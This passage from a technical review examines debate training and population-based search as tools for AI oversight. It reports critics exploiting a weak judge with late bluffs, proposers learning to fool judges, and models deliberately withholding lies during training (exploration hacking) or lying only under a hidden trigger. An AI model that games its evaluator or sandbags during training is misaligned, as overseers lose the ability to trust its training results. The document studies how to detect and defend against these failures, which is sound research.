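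In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker rewrites a prompt without access to the defender's weights, and the two take turns training. The attacker trains with GRPO against the current defender. This amounts to iterated best response, with small training steps in place of full best responses. Nothing in this training keeps the attacker effective against older defenders, and the defender may likewise lose protection against older attacks unless its training data include them.

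### Debate training so far

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest published debate experiment, using competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers only to measure results, and the rewards came from the judge. To train a turn of the debate, they fixed everything before it, sampled several versions of that turn, and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. They updated the model only on the sampled turn, so the critic learned which of several critiques of the same solution worked best.

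| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic before the judge | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics treat several answers to the same question as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They consider the stability of debate training more important than the size of the gain. Accuracy held after its peak when there was a critic, but without one it fell as the proposer learned to fool the judge. Someone who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't decline is worth more than the gain of two percentage points suggests.

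The result depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The critics' instructions had much less effect. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but by the end both groups behaved the same way. They rarely conceded, and they raised either genuine gaps in the reasoning or quibbles about the problem's wording.

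Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment, also from 2026, in which the critic did exploit the judge. The experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. In the two-turn version the critic replied once, and in the four-turn version the proposer answered the critique and the critic had the last word. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both debate versions fell between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. These results come from a single random seed.

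Meanwhile the critic's comments became harsh, emphatic and often baseless, and the weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Accuracy kept rising even as the verdicts got worse.

The debate game shows how both can happen. If the critic gains a third strategy, a bluff, against which honesty wins with probability 0.2 and either lie wins with probability 0.1, its best strategy is to bluff every time, and the judge then rejects four honest answers in five. The proposer still does best by being honest, because a true answer survives a bluff more often than a false one. If the judge believed the bluff equally often whatever the answer, so that every answer won with probability 0.1, every proposer strategy would be part of some equilibrium,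 including always telling crude lies. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a protocol is secure, since the rise may depend on a small remaining difference in how the judge treats true and false answers.

It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In Arcadia Alignment's sampled games, which covered 28 questions in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the solutions selected, but choosing the critic's best attacks instead of random ones made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that frozen critics did no better than having no critic at all. The experiments differ in models, tasks and method. Sampling also can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and applies to others, and Arcadia Alignment notes that its questions may have been too easy, or its proposers too weakly optimised,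 for a stronger critic to matter. If a fixed critic is enough, a growing population of critics would be unnecessary.

Results are also mixed on whether longer debates help. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position and that rebuttals made no difference to the verdict. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, rebuttals helped on coding and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

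None of these debate experiments uses PSRO. Kenton and colleagues train against the current opponent, Arcadia Alignment uses a fixed pool of samples, and Chen and colleagues trained no models in their test of noisy debaters. The closest precedent is the earlier work on negotiation and debate that Hennes and colleagues mention, in which each new response was a prompt rather than a trained model. Someone may have trained debaters with PSRO in work that isn't widely known, but the results described here are evidence about self-play and sampling.

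### What the safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Its first key claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, and this claim rests on three further claims.

**Good debaters exist.** This claim requires that some pair of models with realistic computing power be at equilibrium. The sketch's intended protocol is prover–estimator debate, in which a prover breaks its argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The estimator must need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover, and the intended evidence is a mathematical proof. A restricted game can't replace that proof, because a run with learned responses can't confirm that its final pair is an equilibrium.

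**Training has converged.** The proposed evidence is that further training brings shrinking gains and that the outputs look reasonable. PSRO could help most with this claim. Rewards can level off while both players are still changing, so a developer would freeze the final mixes, train a new response to each and report how much it gains. The payoff table would also show whether the final policies still do well against earlier opponents. This is stronger evidence of convergence, but it covers only the deviations that training can find, and the reported gap was zero in the run that missed the subtle lie.

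**The point of convergence is an equilibrium of the full game.** This is the weakest part of the argument. It requires, among other things, that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. The sketch's evidence is that a program can quickly solve games in which one player commits to a strategy first, if the game is small enough to write as a table. Debate is too large for that, and the sketch notes that a model may have learned things from experience that would take an enormous argument to justify step by step. PSRO doesn't remove this doubt, since double oracle can need exponentially many rounds even with perfect responses.

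In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover–estimator games. The agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into equilibria in which the exchange carried no information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may fail to learn an equilibrium that is good in theory. Their result doesn't refute the protocol, but a proof that good debaters exist isn't enough to show that training will produce them.

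Training might also stop at a local optimum, and the sketch offers no good evidence against this. Keeping a population helps only once an oracle has found the missing strategy. The sketch considers exploration hacking the most important obstacle, but calls that judgement mostly a hunch. Ruling it out requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain one.

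The second key claim of the safety case sketch is that the system makes few mistakes at any approximate equilibrium. Solving the game more accurately can't make this claim true, but it can reveal that the claim is false. If a run on a small version of a protocol ended with a proposer that lied 1/17 of the time, and new responses trained against it gained almost nothing, the protocol's designers would have good reason to change the rules before training a larger model.

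Better search can also make things worse, because if the judge falls for a bluff, a stronger oracle would find that bluff sooner. According to the sketch, exploration guarantees are far more useful if the reward is trustworthy, since with a bad reward more exploration need not lead to better behaviour. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still lists judge exploitation in debate training as an open challenge.

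## Searching for strategies the population lacks

A PSRO run ends with two populations of strategies and a mix over each. The mixes solve the restricted game, but whether they nearly solve the full game depends on strategies that neither population contains. A developer who wants to rely on the result needs to know when the missing strategies are harmless and how to look for the harmful ones.

### When a population is sufficient

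Let P be the proposer's population and Q the critic's. Suppose that every proposer strategy x outside P has a stand-in x* inside P that does at least as well, up to ε, against every critic strategy in the restricted game:

U(x*, y) ≥ U(x, y) − ε for every y in Q.

This is the *coverage condition*. If it holds, then at any equilibrium (p, q) of the restricted game, the proposer can gain at most ε by switching to a strategy outside its population. With w = U(p, q), the proof takes two lines:

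- U(x, q) ≤ U(x*, q) + ε, because q is a mix of strategies in Q and the condition holds against each of them.
- U(x*, q) ≤ w, because x* is in P and (p, q) is an equilibrium of the restricted game.

Together they imply that U(x, q) ≤ w + ε for every proposer strategy x in the full game. If the critic's population meets the corresponding condition with tolerance δ, the exploitability of (p, q) is at most ε + δ.

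In the run that missed the subtle lie, the proposer's population was H and L1 and the critic's was G. The missing lie, L2, wins 0.9 against G, while H, the best substitute in the population, wins 0.6. The condition therefore holds only for ε of at least 0.3, which is also the amount the proposer could gain. A missing lie can also hide a missing check. Without L2, the critic's shortfall is 0, because the missing check S does no better than G against H or L1. Adding L2 to the restricted game raises the shortfall to 0.8, because L2 wins 0.9 against G but only 0.1 against S.

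A population doesn't need a copy of every lie, because coverage depends on payoffs. Suppose that in the version of the debate game with 100 grades of subtle lie, the critic's population holds the generic check and the top check. Every subtle lie wins 0.9 against the generic check and 0.1 against the top one, so any one of them covers the rest. If the critic also has the grade-40 check, one lie is still enough, but it has to be one that this check misses.

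A restricted equilibrium can be safe even when the condition fails. For example, if the critic had both checks while the proposer still lacked L2, the restricted equilibrium H against S would be safe, but H against G would not. Coverage protects a developer whichever equilibrium the solver returns. The proof also works if the stand-in is a mix over P. With mixes allowed, the converse follows from von Neumann's theorem, so the condition holds exactly when P contains a response within ε of the best one to every mix over Q.

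### Training exploiters against frozen play

Developers can't check the condition for every strategy in a large game, so in practice they look for violations. They freeze the critic's mix, train a new proposer policy solely to beat it, and measure how much more the new policy wins than the current proposer does. Then they repeat the process with the roles swapped. Policies trained this way are called *exploiters*. The training resembles that of an ordinary PSRO oracle, but after the run has ended a developer can use a larger training budget and a wider range of methods.

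Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) named the resulting measure in *Approximate Exploitability*. Like the reported gap, approximate exploitability is a lower bound on true exploitability. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a tree search that uses the frozen opponent's policy to predict its moves. In Leduc poker, the neural version of the exploiter found 4.07 of a random player's true exploitability of 4.74.

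They also tested the method on a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, against three bad players whose exploitability they could calculate. The baseline was *local best response*, a shallow search that relies on a hand-written poker rule. The figures are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game.

| Frozen player | True exploitability | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
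| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter missed almost a third of what it could have won from a player who calls every bet. Local best response did well against that player because its rule assumes an opponent who always calls, but it missed a third of what it could have won from the random player. Each search gives a lower bound on a player's exploitability, so a developer can run several and keep the highest figure. In this table, the higher of the two figures is always within about 1% of the true value.

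In chess, the search failed in a way that matters more for oversight. The exploiter learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believe that the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had no reward to learn from. Even with search, the program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, which suggests that winning responses existed. Timbers and colleagues propose starting the exploiter from a network that has learned to predict the results of ordinary games, instead of from random weights.

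In Go, an exploiter found a weakness at every level of search the frozen program used, though finding it took longer when the program searched more. The exploiter waited until the board was nearly full, then passed in a position the program wrongly judged to be won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but the automatic scoring rule did not. An exploiter in a debate could likewise find a flaw in how the judge awards points that has little to do with the argument.

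An exploiter also tests coverage against only one mix. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mix has a single best response, all sufficiently similar mixes have the same one. When the critic has both checks, the proposer's best response is L2 if the probability of S is below 3/8, and H if it is above. A hundred exploiters trained against a critic who always plays S would all return H, while one trained against G alone could find the lie. A developer with a fixed budget therefore learns more about coverage by training against each opponent separately, and against a few widely spaced mixes, than by repeating the search against the equilibrium.

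### Exploiters in StarCraft and Go

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained against exploiters. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, and DeepMind (2019) described their job as exposing the main agent's weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league, including past players. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds to a model trained on human games, so that they would look for new attacks instead of refining old ones. In a simplified version of the game, the main agents' Elo rating against a fixed set of opponents was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds.

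The human games mattered because ordinary exploration would have missed whole strategies. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds any air units. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make air units worthwhile. An exploiter that starts from a model of human play has already been trained on games with air units.

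The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues read as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The same decline would appear if the exploiters' fixed method were no longer good enough to find the main agents' weaknesses. Their reading is more plausible because the main agents also improved against a set of held-out agents, each of which followed a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues also note that AlphaStar's anonymous matches against human players did not directly measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

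Go gives the clearest evidence that a strong program can have serious hidden weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters against frozen copies of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their exploiter started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so they first trained it against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more positions per move. It also learned to predict details of the final result, such as which player would own each point, so it could learn from games it lost.

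The first exploiter tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes and repeated the search. The new exploiter won by surrounding and capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo had failed to protect. Human amateurs can beat both exploiters. A developer who kept only policies with good average results would therefore discard both and lose the evidence that KataGo was exploitable.

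Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested ways of defending KataGo against this ring-shaped, or *cyclic*, attack. One experiment alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, then the exploiter trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo beat all the earlier exploiters, losing only a few per cent of games. But a new exploiter from outside the nine rounds still beat it. The table sets these results beside those of Wang and colleagues. The middle column gives the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

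| Frozen version of KataGo | Positions searched | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| December 2023, after practice against cyclic attacks | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

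These shares suggest that a report of a search that found no exploits would be more useful if it gave the search's compute as a share of the compute used to train the policies. Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability doesn't distinguish a program that loses to one obscure line of play from a program that always resigns. The two differ in how much training it takes to find an exploit, which Tseng and colleagues call *training-compute robustness*. If a developer's exploiters had used 1% of the compute that went into the policies, finding nothing would be weak evidence that no exploit exists, since most of the exploits in the table took a larger share than that to find.

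The nine rounds also show why new seeds and larger budgets are both worth trying. Three of the exploiters did badly against the versions they trained against, and a developer who saw only those rounds would have thought the defence was working. The ninth exploiter, which trained for longer, beat every version. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three had got stuck in local optima and that the versions they faced were no safer than the last one.

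The starting model affects what a search finds. Exploiters that started from the finished cyclic attacker found more cyclic attacks. Tseng's team also started some from a much earlier version, saved before it had learned the attack. One of these found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to take one back. Another rediscovered a cyclic attack.

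A different model may have the same blind spot, however. The cyclic attack worked without changes against other superhuman Go programs, and a program that Tseng and colleagues built on another type of neural network was also vulnerable to it. They suspect self-play is the common cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so an exploiter built on a second model may well miss the same lies.

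### Thirty searches that find nothing

Suppose a developer trains 30 exploiters against the frozen critic, each from a new random seed, and none of them gains more than the tolerance. Let s be the chance that one run finds a gain. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − s)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

At 95% confidence, the chance that a single run finds a gain is below about 9.5%. The Clopper–Pearson intervals that Tseng and colleagues put around their win rates use the same calculation but are two-sided, which would give a limit of 11.6% here.

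A success rate of 9.5% is not small if many more runs follow. The last column below assumes that s is at its limit.

| Runs without a gain | Upper limit on s | Chance that at least one of the next 20 runs finds a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

All of these figures describe the search procedure and put no limit on the probability that a profitable strategy exists. In the run that missed the subtle lie, the oracle never returns L2, so s is zero. No number of runs would find the lie, even though it would gain 0.3.

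The result is almost the same in a less extreme case, the lie that needs five particular steps, each with a probability of 1%. Thirty runs of 250,000 episodes make 7.5 million episodes, and the chance that the lie appears in any of them is about 0.075%. If the policy instead tried the lie once in a million episodes, it would almost certainly appear somewhere in the 30 runs, though training might not then reinforce it. Extra seeds therefore help find moderately rare strategies but are nearly useless for very rare ones.

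Bighashdel and colleagues state that PSRO with an equilibrium solver converges in finite games if the oracle always has a non-zero chance of finding a beneficial deviation. Thirty failures put an upper limit on that chance but don't show that it is above zero. Even if it were 0.1% per attempt, the run would need about a thousand attempts on average to add the missing strategy.

Runs can also be less independent than they seem. Thirty seeds from one starting model measure how much the seed matters for that model. If the developer uses three starting models with ten seeds each, and the starting model alone decides whether a run succeeds, the sample size is three. If no run finds a gain, the 95% upper limit on the share of starting models that would find one is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. A model that deliberately avoids the lie makes the same choice in every run, so its failures are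 not independent evidence.

The win rate measured in each run is an estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,900 matches per exploiter, or some 266,000 in total, is enough to measure all 30 win rates to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. These should be new matches, because the training matches include lucky results that shaped the policy and would bias the estimate.

### Seeding the population with dishonest players

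If a search can't find a strategy, a developer may be able to add it to the population directly. A person can write instructions for a particular kind of lie, or a model can learn it from examples, and neither method requires the policy to discover the lie while exploring for reward. Jang and colleagues found that supervised training quickly restored skills that RL had failed to recover, which suggests that learning from examples can work even on an uncooperative model.

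Seeding repairs the faulty run in two rounds. The table starts where that run stopped. The proposer's oracle still can't find the lie L2, but the developer has added it to the proposer's population.

| Round | Proposer's population | Critic's population | Restricted equilibrium | Critic's response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, before seeding | H, L1 | G | H against G | G, proposer wins 0.6 | 0.3 |
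| 3 | H, L1, L2 | G | L2 against G | S, proposer wins 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | H, L1, L2 | G, S | H against S | S, proposer wins 0.6 | 0 |

The proposer answers every question honestly before and after the repair. The gain is that the critic now has the targeted check.

Without a minimum weight in the mixture, a seed has to be good enough to beat the current critic. The faulty run included a dishonest player from the start, the crude lie L1, but the critic learned nothing from it because G already dealt with it. A poor imitation of L2 can fail too. If it wins only 0.5 against G while honesty wins 0.6, the restricted equilibrium gives the seed no weight, and a critic trained against that equilibrium never trains against the seed. Giving the seed a minimum weight of 5% solves this. If the seed wins 0.1 against S, the critic then scores 0.02 more with S than with G.

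Each seed also adds a row to the payoff table. With 20 critics and 12,100 matches per entry, each row requires 242,000 matches, so a developer can't add every imaginable lie.

Seeding protects against lies someone has thought of, and against other lies only if the critic's new skill carries over to them. The graded debate game is the favourable case, because seeding the lie at grade 40 teaches the critic the grade-40 check, which also catches the 39 weaker lies. Even so, the lie at grade 41 still wins 0.9.

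KataGo's history is less encouraging. Its developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The program then never lost to the original exploiter. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that exploiter further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of its old strategy. The developer added positions from these new attacks too, but another cyclic exploiter won 56% of its games against the next program, which searched 65,536 positions per move. Human players see little difference between these variants and can defend against all of them with about the same effort, but KataGo learned to answer the examples without learning what they had in common.

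A developer can also test the search itself by holding back some known lies from the population and checking whether the exploiters rediscover them. If the exploiters find none of ten such lies, their failure to find any lie that fools the final critic is very weak evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger if they find all ten, although the lies people know about may be easier to find than the rest.

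### Exploration guarantees

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires an exploration guarantee, which in the faulty run would have to rule out the missing 0.3. A developer wouldn't need to define or detect scheming, because the guarantee only concerns how much more reward the model could get in a known game. The sketch lists several ideas for obtaining this guarantee, but none is robust yet.

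A developer can draw many answers to each question from a trusted model, one they have reason to believe isn't holding back, and look at the best. This gives a lower bound on what exploration could achieve. If the trusted model produces the subtle lie in 1% of its answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 answers contains it. But a trusted model is often weaker, and may be unable to tell the lie at all.

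A model could estimate how much reward further exploration might bring the debater, and so whether the debater has run out of good options. The model would have to extrapolate to kinds of lies that no run had yet produced.

A developer can test for exploration hacking by freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, the sketch counts this as evidence against exploration hacking. In the debate game, a proposer that always answers honestly wins 0.6 against either check, so it passes this test however long the critic trains. A proposer that knows the subtle lie and is saving it for later also passes. The test can expose a proposer whose current play is weaker than it looks, such as one that tells L2 to a critic that hasn't yet learned S. Exposing a withheld attack requires training the proposer against a frozen critic, and that training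 depends on the proposer's willingness to explore.

The sketch suggests looking in the model's weights for structure which indicates that a little more training data would greatly raise the reward. It also suggests explanations of the model's internal workings that could distinguish a model at equilibrium from one that has failed to explore. These ideas fit Jang and colleagues' definition of exploration hacking, in which a slight change to the weights would bring out the hidden behaviour. According to the sketch, some new technique that looks inside the model will very likely be necessary.

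The other half of that definition is that a similar prompt would bring the behaviour out. The sketch therefore proposes eliciting "bad" contexts, in which the model would answer differently from the way it answers in training. Suppose the proposer is honest in every training debate but tells the subtle lie when its instructions imply that training is over. A developer who found those instructions would know that the model can tell the lie and that its honest record is misleading. They could also run the model under those instructions and add it to the population as a seed, and the critic would then learn the targeted check without anyone having to think of the lie beforehand. The sketch adds that the same method might supply training data that is closer to real use, which would reduce the change in behaviour after deployment.

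Such a method may be needed more in debate than elsewhere, because early results from Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) suggest that exploration hacking could be a more serious problem there than in standard RL.

Looking for contexts is still a search, and it can fail for the same reasons as a search for strategies. If the model lied only after seeing one particular 20-digit number, trying random prompts would practically never reveal it, and 30 or even 30,000 failed attempts wouldn't rule it out. The sketch therefore relies on interpretability and the mathematical study of trained networks for a way to find these contexts, since a method that could read the trigger from the weights wouldn't have to guess the number.
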